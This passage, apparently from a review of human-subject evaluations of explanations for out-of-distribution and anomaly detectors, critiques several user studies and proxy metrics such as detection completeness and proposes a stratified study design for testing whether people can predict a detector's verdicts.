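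| What the other model had learned | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

In another experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps made of random noise scored close to zero. The heatmaps from the two models therefore looked fairly alike, even though one model had learned nothing about clothing. But when the researchers ranked the pixels by importance, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.01 for these three methods. The heatmaps probably looked alike because the outline of a shirt or shoe remains visible whatever the model has learned.

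This suggests that people would struggle to recognise an unfamiliar input from its heatmap. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment kept the image the same and changed the model, whereas someone using a detector has one model and many images.

### Turning a detector's score into a confidence score

Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, showed people the output of an actual OOD detector. They used three classifiers that look for skin lesions in photographs, breathing problems in lung sounds and Parkinson's disease in motion data. A detector checked each input, and they converted its score into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100.

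They set the scale using the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. Accepted inputs get a confidence score from 90 to 100, and flagged inputs get a lower one. The score measures how typical the input is, but many people would probably read a score of 95 as a 95% chance that the diagnosis is right. The lung classifier was correct on only 78.5% of its ID test recordings. Since about 95% of such recordings score 90 or more, many wrong diagnoses would too.

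The participants were 192 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw 24 scenarios, half with the confidence score and half without. The scenarios covered all three types of data, ID and OOD inputs, and positive and negative diagnoses. For each scenario, participants rated how much they trusted the result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

The confidence score affected both answers. The table gives the effect sizes, where 0 means no difference between scenarios with and without the score:

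| Scenarios | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to decide |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.393 | 0.178 |
| ID inputs (high scores) | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| OOD inputs (low scores) | 0.317 | 0.158 |
| Positive diagnoses | 0.394 | 0.258 |
| Negative diagnoses | 0.393 | 0.100 |

Park and colleagues report that high scores increased trust and low scores reduced it. The effect on decisions was less than half as large, and people only said what they would do in a hypothetical situation. The increase for ID inputs was larger than the decrease for OOD inputs, which is a drawback in a warning system, whose main purpose is to stop people from acting on bad results.

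ID inputs always came with high scores and OOD inputs with low ones, so participants could respond sensibly by following the score. The study can't show whether they would notice when the detector is wrong. Park and colleagues' own measurements suggest that noticing would matter. With images from an older collection of skin lesions, the skin classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, but the Mahalanobis detector flagged only about 10% of the images. The rest would have received a confidence score of at least 90.

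One part of the study comes closer to testing whether people understand the detector. After the scenarios for each type of data, participants saw five new inputs and picked the ones they expected to get a high confidence score. Park and colleagues scored the answers with the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{number of inputs both picked and high-scoring}}{\text{number of inputs picked, high-scoring or both}}$$

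The average was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for motion data. Park and colleagues conclude that participants had learned from the confidence scores, but they had no comparison group that answered the question without seeing the scores. The averages are also less impressive than they look, because if three of the five inputs have high confidence scores, someone who picks all five gets 3/5, or 0.60.

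Participants' own judgement could also explain much of the result. The OOD images Park and colleagues used to test their detectors included faces, frogs and airplanes, and anyone can see that an airplane isn't a skin lesion. Participants did best with images, where it is easiest to see what doesn't belong, and worst with graphs of motion data. One would expect this pattern if they had learned nothing and relied on common sense.

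The study therefore tests how people react to a detector's output more than whether they understand it. It also doesn't test an explanation, because the confidence score doesn't show why an input is unusual. Park and colleagues suggest assigning the scores at random in a future study, to separate the effect of the scores from people's own impression of the input.

### Unfamiliar cases without a warning

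Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested what happens when people receive no warning. Participants made predictions with the help of a classifier, and half of the cases came from a group missing from the classifier's training data. The three tasks were predicting whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and guessing someone's profession from a short biography.

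The researchers created the OOD cases by splitting each dataset. They trained the classifiers for the first two tasks only on defendants above a certain age (25 or 26) and treated younger defendants as OOD. In the biography task, they treated texts shorter than 281 characters as OOD. Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups, and each participant judged ten ID and ten OOD cases.

The table gives the accuracy of the classifier and of the participants who worked without it:

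| Task | People, ID | Classifier, ID | People, OOD | Classifier, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Liu and colleagues hoped that people with AI assistance would do better than the classifier alone on OOD cases, because people might notice when a learned pattern no longer applies. In all three tasks, assisted participants did worse than the classifier on ID cases. The gap was smaller on OOD cases, but they never did significantly better than the classifier there. The smaller gap isn't good evidence that they recognised unfamiliar cases, because the classifier got worse on OOD cases and the gap also shrank for the people in the table, who had no help.

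The results on overtrust need similar care. Liu and colleagues define overtrust as how often people agree with the classifier when it is wrong. In the pretrial task, overtrust was lower for OOD cases than for ID cases in all six groups, including the group that never saw the classifier's predictions. The task had only two possible answers, so agreeing with a wrong prediction meant giving the wrong answer. People can't trust a prediction they haven't seen, so the difference must come partly from the cases themselves.

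A better measure of overtrust subtracts this background level:

$$\text{Added overtrust} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong, shown}) - P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong, not shown})$$

On OOD cases in the pretrial task, all three groups that saw the classifier's predictions during the test agreed with wrong predictions significantly more often than the group that had no AI assistance. This is some evidence that seeing the predictions made people more likely to repeat the classifier's mistakes.

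Some participants were given interactive explanations, which let them edit a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and watch the prediction change. They were not significantly more accurate than participants who saw only coloured highlights, or less likely to agree with wrong predictions. But in the two tasks about defendants, they were more likely to say the assistance was useful.

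After using the interactive explanations, participants in the reoffending task were more likely to say that race and sex had influenced their decisions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the explanations reinforced people's existing biases. The explanations also leave out a limit of the classifier. A slider can show how the prediction changes with age, but not that the training data included no one under 25, so the display looks equally informative above and below that age.

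The study measures how well people perform a task with a classifier. It provides little evidence about detectors, because participants saw neither a verdict nor any other sign that a case was unfamiliar. A researcher could easily adapt the design by running a detector on the same cases, then showing one group only the flags and another group the flags with explanations. The age limit would also give participants a simple rule to discover, provided the detector follows it.

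### Judging an anomaly detector's predictions

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* tested explanations of CONVAD, a system that does detect unusual inputs. CONVAD looks for concepts such as "hole" or "dark interior" in a photograph of a hazelnut and calculates an anomaly score from them. The user sees a list of the most influential concepts and a heatmap. A separate part of the system produces the heatmap and can also trigger a detection. The concepts determined the final prediction in roughly nine out of ten cases, so the list doesn't give the real reason for the prediction in the rest.

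The researchers compared CONVAD with AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV, two systems that use language models to describe anomalies in words. The 32 participants were graduate students and researchers, who gave 582 responses in total. Let *q*₁ be a participant's answer on whether the prediction was correct (yes, no or unsure) and *q*₂ their answer on whether the explanation was helpful (yes, partly or no). With *m* = 1 if the prediction was actually correct and *m* = 0 if it was not, the scores over *N* responses are:

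$$\text{Effective} = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{q_1 \neq \text{unsure},\; q_2 \neq \text{no},\; (q_1 = \text{yes} \Leftrightarrow m = 1)\}\big|$$

$$\text{Misleading} = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{q_1 \neq \text{unsure},\; q_2 \neq \text{no},\; (q_1 = \text{yes} \Leftrightarrow m = 0)\}\big|$$

All other responses count as useless. The second formula covers people who reject a correct prediction as well as those who accept a wrong one. These were the results:

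| Response | CONVAD | Anomaly-OV | AnomalyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55.6% | 59.2% | 33.2% |
| Partly helpful | 28.6% | 22.5% | 22.6% |
| Not helpful | 15.8% | 18.3% | 44.2% |
| Effective | 73.5% | 60.7% | 33.2% |
| Misleading | 3.1% | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Useless | 23.5% | 27.6% | 48.4% |

CONVAD and Anomaly-OV did not differ significantly in how helpful people found them (p = 0.36). CONVAD's main advantage was that people who found its explanations helpful rarely misjudged its predictions. With the useless responses excluded, participants correctly judged 96% of CONVAD's predictions, compared with 84% for Anomaly-OV and 64% for AnomalyGPT.

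The combined score can't separate the quality of an explanation from the accuracy of the detector, because the researchers did not balance correct and incorrect predictions. This can even reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose that one detector is right 95% of the time, and its users believe every prediction and find every explanation helpful. Another is right only 70% of the time, but its users find the explanations helpful and correctly judge 90% of its predictions, whether these are right or wrong:

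| | Detector right 95% of the time | Detector right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 95% | 90% |
| Misleading | 5% | 10% |
| Correct predictions judged correctly | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong predictions judged correctly | 0% | 90% |

The first detector scores better on both of the study's measures, although its users never notice a mistake. To avoid such misleading scores, researchers should report people's judgements separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

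The score also doesn't show whether people learned something from the explanation or saw it for themselves. Someone who notices a hole in a hazelnut may call the explanation helpful only because it mentions the hole. A control group that saw only the image and the prediction would have shown how often people judge correctly without an explanation.

The comparison between systems has further weaknesses, which the researchers partly acknowledge. Participants mostly saw different images for each system, so some systems may have had easier ones. Participants also saw no heatmaps for Anomaly-OV, which doesn't produce them. The study tests how well people can check a detector's predictions, not whether they know what it will flag.

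### When the system declines to answer

Many systems that use an OOD detector hide the classifier's answer when the detector flags an input. Developers often assume that people will then decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

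The clinicians treated simulated patients, based on 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. Patients with this condition can have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these, and each has its own treatment. An AI model gave a separate score for each of the three. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the AI withheld some predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

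The clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% when they saw the AI's inaccurate predictions. Withholding those predictions recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Clinicians were also significantly more likely to mistakenly leave a condition untreated when predictions were withheld than when they worked without AI. This was especially true of clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before.

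A possible explanation is that clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had ticked a box before starting, confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Practice or tiredness may also have affected the comparison, because the three cases without AI always came first.

Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses, rather than an OOD detector, to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. A real detector would make many more mistakes. The clinicians also received no reason for the missing predictions, so the experiment measures how people react to an abstention, not whether they understand it.

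Explaining what an abstention means might help clinicians. For example, they could be told that the system withheld its prediction because the X-ray was unusually dark, which has nothing to do with whether the patient has pneumonia. To test this, a study would need three groups: one without AI, one that sees unexplained abstentions and one that sees explained abstentions. It should report missed treatments and unnecessary treatments separately, since an average could hide a shift from one to the other.

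Adding an explanation may not be enough. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

Researchers also can't rely on clinicians to report how an explanation influenced them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a 2024 study of radiologists by Prinster and others, in which the format of the explanation affected both accuracy and willingness to accept the AI's advice. Explanations that pointed to features of the image at hand worked better than explanations based on prototypes. The radiologists were largely unaware that the format had influenced them.

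## Ratings, computed scores and simulated users as substitutes

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers often evaluate explanations with ratings, computed scores or simulated users instead. These substitutes can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people. Whether they can replace the test depends on how well they predict what people would do.

### Rankings by users

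Feng (2023), in *PARs*, asked 30 people who regularly use anomaly detectors at work to rank six forms of explanation by usefulness. Feng's own form is the predicate-based association rule (PAR), which describes a pattern that normal data follow. The example in the study was a water tank with a level of 11.1, a running pump, a closed valve and a temperature of 25. Each form explained the anomaly in its own way:

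| Form | Explanation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| PAR | If the level is above 10 and the pump is on, the valve should be open | 1.4 |
| Anchor | If the level is above 10, the pump is on and the valve is closed, the reading is an anomaly | 2.3 |
| LIME | A weight for each condition, such as 0.4 for "valve closed" | 3.8 |
| SHAP | A weight for each feature, with an arrow for its direction | 4.1 |
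| COIN | A weight for each feature, without a direction | 4.1 |
| SOAM | A list of the abnormal features: level, pump and valve | 5.3 |

If people had no preference, every form would average 3.5. Of the 30 participants, 24 ranked PAR first, mainly because they found rules easier to understand and a PAR identifies the feature that is probably at fault.

Feng asked participants to assume that all the explanations were accurate. The ranking therefore measures which form of explanation people prefer, and a PAR with the wrong rule would have ranked just as high. Participants also saw only one example, in which the rule matched common sense about water tanks. They might have liked PARs less if the rule had linked two sensors for no obvious reason.

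Feng used the five best rules for a single anomaly to look for anomalies in the rest of the test data. On average, the rules had a precision of 67% and a recall of 39%, so about a third of what they flagged was normal and they missed most anomalies. Rules that explain one anomaly don't have to cover the others, but someone who treated them as a general description of anomalies would often be wrong.

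Feng learns PARs from the training data and says they explain why an input is abnormal, not how the detector reached its decision. If two detectors flag the same reading, the user sees the same rule for both, even if one detector reacted to the valve and the other to the temperature. The study's wording could easily mislead people into thinking the rule describes the detector, because it said that a reading that breaks the rule "is classified as an anomaly".

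People can prefer an explanation format that doesn't help them predict the detector. In the study of product reviews, participants gave the best average rank to the format whose users had lost the most accuracy. A ranking can still identify formats that people would refuse to use, and an engineer who has to repair the tank may still be better off with a PAR than with a list of weights.

### Detection completeness

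A computed score needs no participants at all. Choi and colleagues use one called detection completeness to check whether a set of concepts contains enough information to reproduce the detector's behaviour. They calculate it as follows:

1. They compute the concept scores for every patch of an image.
2. A small neural network uses only these scores to rebuild the classifier's internal features.
3. They pass the rebuilt features through the rest of the classifier and run the detector on the result.

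If the concepts capture everything the detector uses, the rebuilt detector should separate ID from OOD images as well as the original does. Detection completeness compares the AUROC of the two:

$$\text{Detection completeness} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{rebuilt}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

Here the rebuilt AUROC is the highest that any rebuilding network could achieve, which the researchers approximate by training one. Suppose that the original detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and the rebuilt one reaches 0.884:

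$$\frac{0.884 - 0.5}{0.90 - 0.5} = \frac{0.384}{0.40} = 0.96$$

The formula subtracts 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing. Otherwise, concepts with no useful information would still get a completeness of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56.

Classification completeness works the same way but uses the classifier's accuracy. Choi and colleagues first learned concepts for the classifier alone, using an earlier method by Yeh and others. These concepts reached a classification completeness of 0.977 but a detection completeness of only 0.774 for the MSP detector and 0.671 for the energy detector.

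For example, suppose the classifier gives "collie" a probability of 0.99 and the rebuilt version gives it 0.60. Both predict the same class, but an MSP detector with a threshold of 0.9 would accept the first and flag the second. Concepts that are good enough to explain a classifier may therefore leave out much of what its detector responds to.

To fix this, Choi and colleagues also penalised rebuilt features and detector scores that differed from the originals. They rewarded concepts that separate accepted inputs from flagged ones. The full method raised detection completeness to 0.960 for MSP and 0.943 for energy.

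Even perfect completeness wouldn't guarantee that the rebuilt detector gives the same verdicts. AUROC depends only on how ID images rank against OOD images overall, so individual scores can change without affecting it. The table shows four hypothetical images and a threshold of 4:

| Image | Original score | Original verdict | Rebuilt score | Rebuilt verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image A | 8 | ID | 3 | OOD |
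| ID image B | 3 | OOD | 8 | ID |
| OOD image C | 5 | ID | 1 | OOD |
| OOD image D | 1 | OOD | 5 | ID |

Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.75, because the ID image scores higher in three of the four pairs. Completeness is therefore 1, even though the detectors give different verdicts on every image. The full method also penalizes differences between individual scores, which makes such a case unlikely, but the completeness score would not reveal it. Researchers should also report how often the two detectors give the same verdict.

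A user also gets much less information than the rebuilding network. In the collie example, the method found 100 distinct concepts, and the network receives a score for each one in every patch of the image. The published dolphin chart shows only five concepts. A completeness of 0.96 doesn't measure how well someone could predict the verdict from five bars.

### Concept separability

Choi and colleagues also measure whether accepted and flagged inputs have visibly different concept scores. They call this concept separability. For a single concept, it is the squared difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread within the groups:

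$$J = \frac{(\bar{v}_{\text{ID}} - \bar{v}_{\text{OOD}})^2}{\sum_{\text{ID}} (v - \bar{v}_{\text{ID}})^2 + \sum_{\text{OOD}} (v - \bar{v}_{\text{OOD}})^2}$$

Each image's group depends on the detector's verdict, not on the image's true origin. Suppose three accepted images score 9, 10 and 11 on "furry dog skin", and three flagged images score 1, 2 and 3. The averages are 10 and 2, so the numerator is (10 − 2)² = 64. The squared deviations add up to 2 in each group, so the denominator is 4 and *J* = 64/4 = 16. If the flagged images scored 7, 8 and 9 instead, *J* would be 4/4 = 1.

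With several concepts, the same idea uses matrices:

$$J = \operatorname{tr}\left(S_w^{-1} S_b\right)$$

*S*_b describes the difference between the group averages, *S*_w describes the spread within the groups, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix.

The size of *J* is hard to interpret, so Choi and colleagues report the median relative improvement across all classes over the concepts learned for the classifier alone. For the MSP detector, the full method scored 2.756. The baseline should score exactly 0 by this definition, but the published table gives it 0.694. The increase still suggests a large improvement, but neither number is easy to interpret on its own.

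High separability means that accepted and flagged images differ in their concept scores, but people may not be able to see the difference. Suppose accepted images always score slightly higher on "furry dog skin" than on "oval dog face", flagged images do the reverse, and both scores vary widely from image to image. Separability would be high because the formula accounts for combinations of concepts, but each bar alone would look much the same in both groups. Separability also doesn't depend on whether anyone can tell what a concept represents.

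The two measures can also conflict. For the energy detector, Choi and colleagues got a completeness of 0.965 when they trained the concepts without the separability term and 0.943 with it. A researcher who picks concepts for clearer charts may therefore get charts that describe the detector less completely.

### How many features an analyst needs to see

Some computed scores use a simulated user to model the person who reads the explanation. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) describes an imagined analyst who checks the inputs that an anomaly detector finds most unusual. The explanation presents features one at a time, most important first, and the analyst stops when there is enough evidence to decide that the input is an anomaly. The number of features needed is called the minimum feature prefix, and a lower number means less work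 for the analyst.

Siddiqui and colleagues used random forests, models that combine many decision trees, in place of a person. They trained one forest for each set of features on data labelled as normal or anomalous. Each forest uses the features revealed so far to estimate the probability that an input is normal. The simulated analyst recognises an anomaly once this probability falls to a threshold.

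Suppose the probability is 0.45 after one feature, 0.25 after two and 0.08 after three. An analyst with a threshold of 0.3 needs two features, and analysts with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1 need three. Siddiqui and colleagues averaged the results over these three thresholds, which gives 2.67 features here.

They compared several ways of ordering the features on more than 10,000 benchmarks derived from seven datasets. "Marginal" methods start with the features that look most unusual on their own. "Dropout" methods start with the features whose removal would make the input look most normal. Both did better than a random order. The marginal methods were significantly better than dropout on four of the seven datasets and never significantly worse. On a separate set of about 620,000 network connections with 41 features each, the simulated analyst needed about one feature on average with the marginal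 methods.

Few human studies could compare explanations on this scale. But the random forests that stood in for analysts had learned from the correct labels what anomalies in each dataset look like, which a real analyst may not know. A person might also need to see several related features before any of them made sense. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on which model simulates the analyst, and they leave testing another model to future work.

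Explanations also score well on this measure if they help an analyst recognise real anomalies, which isn't the same as helping the analyst understand the detector. If the detector flags a fraudulent payment because of its unusual time of day, but the evidence of fraud is in the recipient's address, an explanation that correctly puts the time first would score worse than one that puts the address first. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on both the detector and the explanation.

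The minimum feature prefix counts only anomalies, so a participant who calls every input an anomaly after seeing one feature would get the best possible score. Studies that use this measure with real people should therefore include normal inputs.

### Training a model to take the test

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed a more general method, SimEvals, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. The researcher trains a machine learning model, called the agent, to answer the questions that participants would get. For forward simulation, the agent has to predict the system's output from an input and its explanation. The researcher trains one agent for each explanation method and compares the agents' accuracy on new examples. If an agent can't learn to answer the questions, the explanation probably doesn't contain the information that people would need.

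Chen and colleagues tested this on three tasks. For forward simulation, they compared their agents with human results from Hase and Bansal. For the other two, they recruited 20 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk for each explanation. In the counterfactual task, participants judged whether the output would rise if one feature increased. In the data error task, they judged whether someone had filled in missing ages in the training data with the average age. One of the explanation methods, the generalised additive model (GAM), shows each feature's effect separately.

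| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

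The agent's results matched people's on the large differences between explanations. LIME was by far the best explanation for the counterfactual task, both for the agent and for people, but SHAP and GAM were clearly better for finding the data error. These differences between groups of people were statistically significant in both tasks. The results also show that a researcher has to simulate the specific task, because an explanation that works well for one task can be almost useless for another.

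The agent's results don't match people's where the differences between conditions are small. In the counterfactual task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than without an explanation, while people did worse. One possible reason is that people might assume a positive SHAP value means that raising the feature would raise the output, which isn't necessarily true. An agent makes no such assumption before training.

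The forward simulation results are weaker evidence because the human data don't establish that LIME is better than Anchor. The methods rank in the same order for agents and people, but LIME users scored only 6.1 points higher than Anchor users, and each human average has a margin of error of more than 8 points.

Chen and colleagues warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy. With the explanations that worked best, the agents were 18 to 36 points more accurate than people. Many of the agents had learned from 1,000 examples, while the Mechanical Turk workers had 15. But the number of examples doesn't explain the whole gap, because an agent with LIME reached 94.5% on the counterfactual task after seeing 16.

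SimEvals would be easy to adapt to an OOD detector. The agent could receive the bars for an image and the ID profile, and learn to predict the detector's verdict. If it did no better than an agent that saw only the image, the researcher would have good reason to improve the chart before recruiting anyone. A high score would be less informative, because the explanation might give away the verdict.

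### Simulated users with human limits

An agent with unlimited memory is a poor model of a person, so Nofshin, Brown and colleagues tried to build a more realistic one in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024). Their simulated user is a decision tree that checks at most two conditions in a row and rounds every number to one significant figure. In one version, it also uses only the two features with the largest weights when it combines features and weights to predict the output.

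Simulations by Nofshin and colleagues suggested that people need faithful explanations to predict an AI system's output, and explanations that stay similar for similar inputs to predict the effect of a change. They also suggested that short explanations matter more to people who can take in less information. The researchers report that these predictions held for real users, and that the simulated users best matched the people who performed best. Such simulations may therefore overestimate how well other people would perform.

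The test was also favourable to the simulation. Nofshin and colleagues used artificial functions instead of trained models and kept the conditions in which the simulated users' results differed between explanations. They recommend using the test questions most likely to show the effect. This is a sensible way to check whether a predicted effect exists, but it doesn't show how often the simulation would be right about an ordinary set of inputs.

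### Whether more accurate explanations help people

Computed scores such as completeness are useful substitutes only if better scores lead to better human results. Baer and colleagues note that an earlier study by Colin and colleagues found no clear link between how correct heatmaps were and how well people predicted the model's behavior. With some sets of images, people did worse with the more correct heatmaps. But such studies compare methods that also differ in appearance and complexity, so researchers can't tell which difference affected people.

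Baer and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with artificial time series by changing only the position of the highlighted region. Each series had 200 points, 30 of which contained a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B). The rest of the curve rose and fell at random by similar amounts, so people needed the heatmap to find the right place. They then had to work out for themselves that the curve's shape there determined the class.

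The table gives the results for the 20 test questions, on which guessing would score 50%. The last column shows how many people correctly described the pattern afterwards:

| Overlap with the correct region | Average accuracy | Described the pattern correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Large differences in correctness clearly affected accuracy, which was 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap than at 100% (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2). Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85% than at 100%, but the interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. It is therefore unclear from this experiment whether moderately improving an already fairly accurate explanation would help people.

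Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop in accuracy of 10 points or more between 70% and 55% overlap. They interpret the overall pattern as a threshold below which further errors make no difference. A simpler explanation is that people at 70% overlap were already close to guessing. Their accuracy was only 4.4 points above chance (50%), and it could fall below chance only if the heatmaps led them to consistently wrong answers. A steady decline that stops at chance fits the results as well as a threshold does.

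Even at 100% overlap, only 23 of 51 people answered at least 16 of the 20 questions correctly, and just 12 of those 23 described the correct pattern. A computed score can't detect these differences between people, because all 51 saw equally correct heatmaps.

The experiment also tested ratings. At 100% overlap, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although the group's average accuracy was barely above chance. Baer and colleagues asked for five ratings, including how complete and how helpful the explanations were. With fully correct heatmaps, the correlations between these ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most were close to zero. Ratings were therefore most informative when the explanations were correct, which a researcher usually can't confirm for a real model.

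These results come from one simple pattern and a simulated AI that was always right. Real heatmaps can be wrong in other ways, such as by highlighting several unrelated regions. Since every group saw heatmaps, the experiment can't show whether the less accurate ones were useless or made people do worse than they would have without a heatmap.

The overlap percentages also can't be converted to other measures, so they don't show whether a detection completeness of 0.96 is high enough. Choi and colleagues' two sets of concepts for the MSP detector, with completeness of 0.774 and 0.960, could provide a first test. One group would see charts made from the first set and another group charts made from the second, and both would predict the detector's verdicts. But the two sets also differ in how specific their concepts are, so a difference between the groups might not be due to completeness.

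## Choosing inputs, controls and sample size

Choi and colleagues never tested their bar charts on people, so the charts make a useful example for planning a study. Predicting the verdict is the simplest to start with of the seven abilities a study could measure. The study would test whether people who have seen the charts predict the energy detector's verdicts better than people who haven't.

Participants predict the detector's verdicts for 48 photographs, study a separate set of photographs with the verdicts shown, and then predict the same 48 again. Some participants also see the charts while studying. Nobody sees a chart while predicting, because it could reveal the verdict.

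Researchers have used most parts of this design, mainly with classifiers. The design as a whole is a proposal, and so are two of its parts: choosing photographs on which people and the detector disagree, and showing one group explanations of a different detector.

### Sorting the photographs

The researcher first runs the detector on a large pool of photographs and records each photograph's verdict, predicted class and true origin. For OOD photographs, the researcher also records whether they show a new kind of object or a known kind with a changed appearance.

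The researcher then draws a fixed number of photographs from each combination, a method called stratified sampling. A random sample of ordinary inputs would contain very few flags. It would also miss many rare kinds of input, as the calculation with 20 photographs and the clipped collies showed.

With two verdicts, three origins (ID, new kind of object, changed appearance) and four predicted classes, there are 24 combinations. Two photographs from each make 48. Each of these divisions blocks a way of scoring well without understanding the detector:

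- **Verdict.** Half of the photographs are flagged, so always giving the same answer scores 50%.
- **Origin and type of shift.** The detector flagged half of the photographs of each origin, so knowing where they came from doesn't help.
- **Predicted class.** Half of the photographs labelled "collie" are flagged, and the same is true of the other three classes. Participants therefore can't succeed by learning that the detector dislikes collies.

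The predicted class also matters because the charts may describe the detector better for some classes than for others. Choi and colleagues also define detection completeness for a single predicted class, using only the images that received that label. A researcher could choose two classes with high completeness and two with low. If the charts help only with the high-completeness classes, the concepts are more likely to be the problem than the bar chart format.

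Photographs with a changed appearance can be anything from slightly blurred to unrecognisable, so it helps to grade them. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) measures how much worse people perform on distorted images than on the originals, then sorts the distortions into four groups by the size of this drop. The study's 16 photographs with a changed appearance could then include four from each group. The grades describe what is hard for people, and the detector may react strongly to a distortion that people barely notice.

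The OOD photographs should come from several collections, so that participants can't just learn what one collection looks like. None should come from the collection used to make the charts. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an extra set of OOD images to learn its concepts. The charts might work unusually well on images from that set, so testing participants on those images could overestimate how much the charts help with unfamiliar ones.

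### Photographs on which people and the detector disagree

An explanation can improve people's answers only if some were wrong before. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), by researchers at Oregon State University, describes two studies that illustrate this. Both studies tested explanations that reduce a network's decision to a few visual features and show each feature as a heatmap.

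In one study, people sorted breast cancer cells into four categories. After a short learning period, they did almost as well as the networks, and the explanations did not improve their performance. The researchers had expected the task to be difficult for anyone without training in molecular biology.

In the other study, non-experts had to tell apart five types of seagull that look very similar. Their accuracy was 56% without the explanations and 72% with them. The researchers report this as a 28% improvement, which is relative to the 56% baseline (16/56). The absolute gain was 16 percentage points, a little over a third of the 44 points needed to reach 100%.

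The seagull study measured how well people classify birds, not whether they can predict the network's outputs. A participant might learn from a heatmap which part of a gull to look at and still not know which gulls the network misclassifies. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* itself warns against mistaking skill at the task for understanding of the model.

For a study of a detector, the photographs themselves don't have to be hard to recognise. What matters is how often people's own judgement differs from the verdict. Suppose that the two match on 76 of 100 photographs. A participant who ignores the explanations scores 76%. Another participant learns enough from the charts to get 6 of the other 24 right, but becomes confused about 2 of the 76:

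$$76 + 6 - 2 = 80$$

Learning could show only on the 24 disagreement items, where accuracy rose from 0% to 25%. The 4-point rise in the overall score understates this improvement.

The researcher still needs the other 76 photographs to rule out guessing. A participant who answered half of all the questions at random would also get about 6 of the 24 disagreement items right, but would get about 19 of the other 76 wrong, lowering the total score to 63%. The participant who learned from the charts got only 2 of those 76 wrong.

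A better test contains equal numbers of photographs on which people and the detector agree and disagree. In the proposed study, each of the 24 combinations supplies one of each. People who follow their own judgement then score 50%, and so do people who always answer the opposite, which participants may try once they notice that the detector often disagrees with them. Someone who learned as much as the participant above would score about 61%, a gain of 11 points instead of 4.

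The table gives possible disagreement items for the class "collie". The energy detector did accept a scene with fur in it, and the other examples are hypothetical.

| Origin | Flagged, though people expect it to pass | Accepted, though people expect a flag |
|---|---|---|
| ID | Ordinary-looking collie | Collie with its fur clipped short |
| New kind of object | Similar dog of a breed missing from the training data | Scene with fur in it |
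| Changed appearance | Very slightly blurred collie | Drawing of a collie |

Known weaknesses of detectors are a good source of such items. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied images that contain artefacts, such as unwanted marks. Detectors were typically better at catching a subtle artefact when its colour was similar to that of the part of the image the classifier relies on. The researchers labelled artefacts by colour in 11,355 images, and made copies with the colours swapped to check that the effect didn't come from the datasets.

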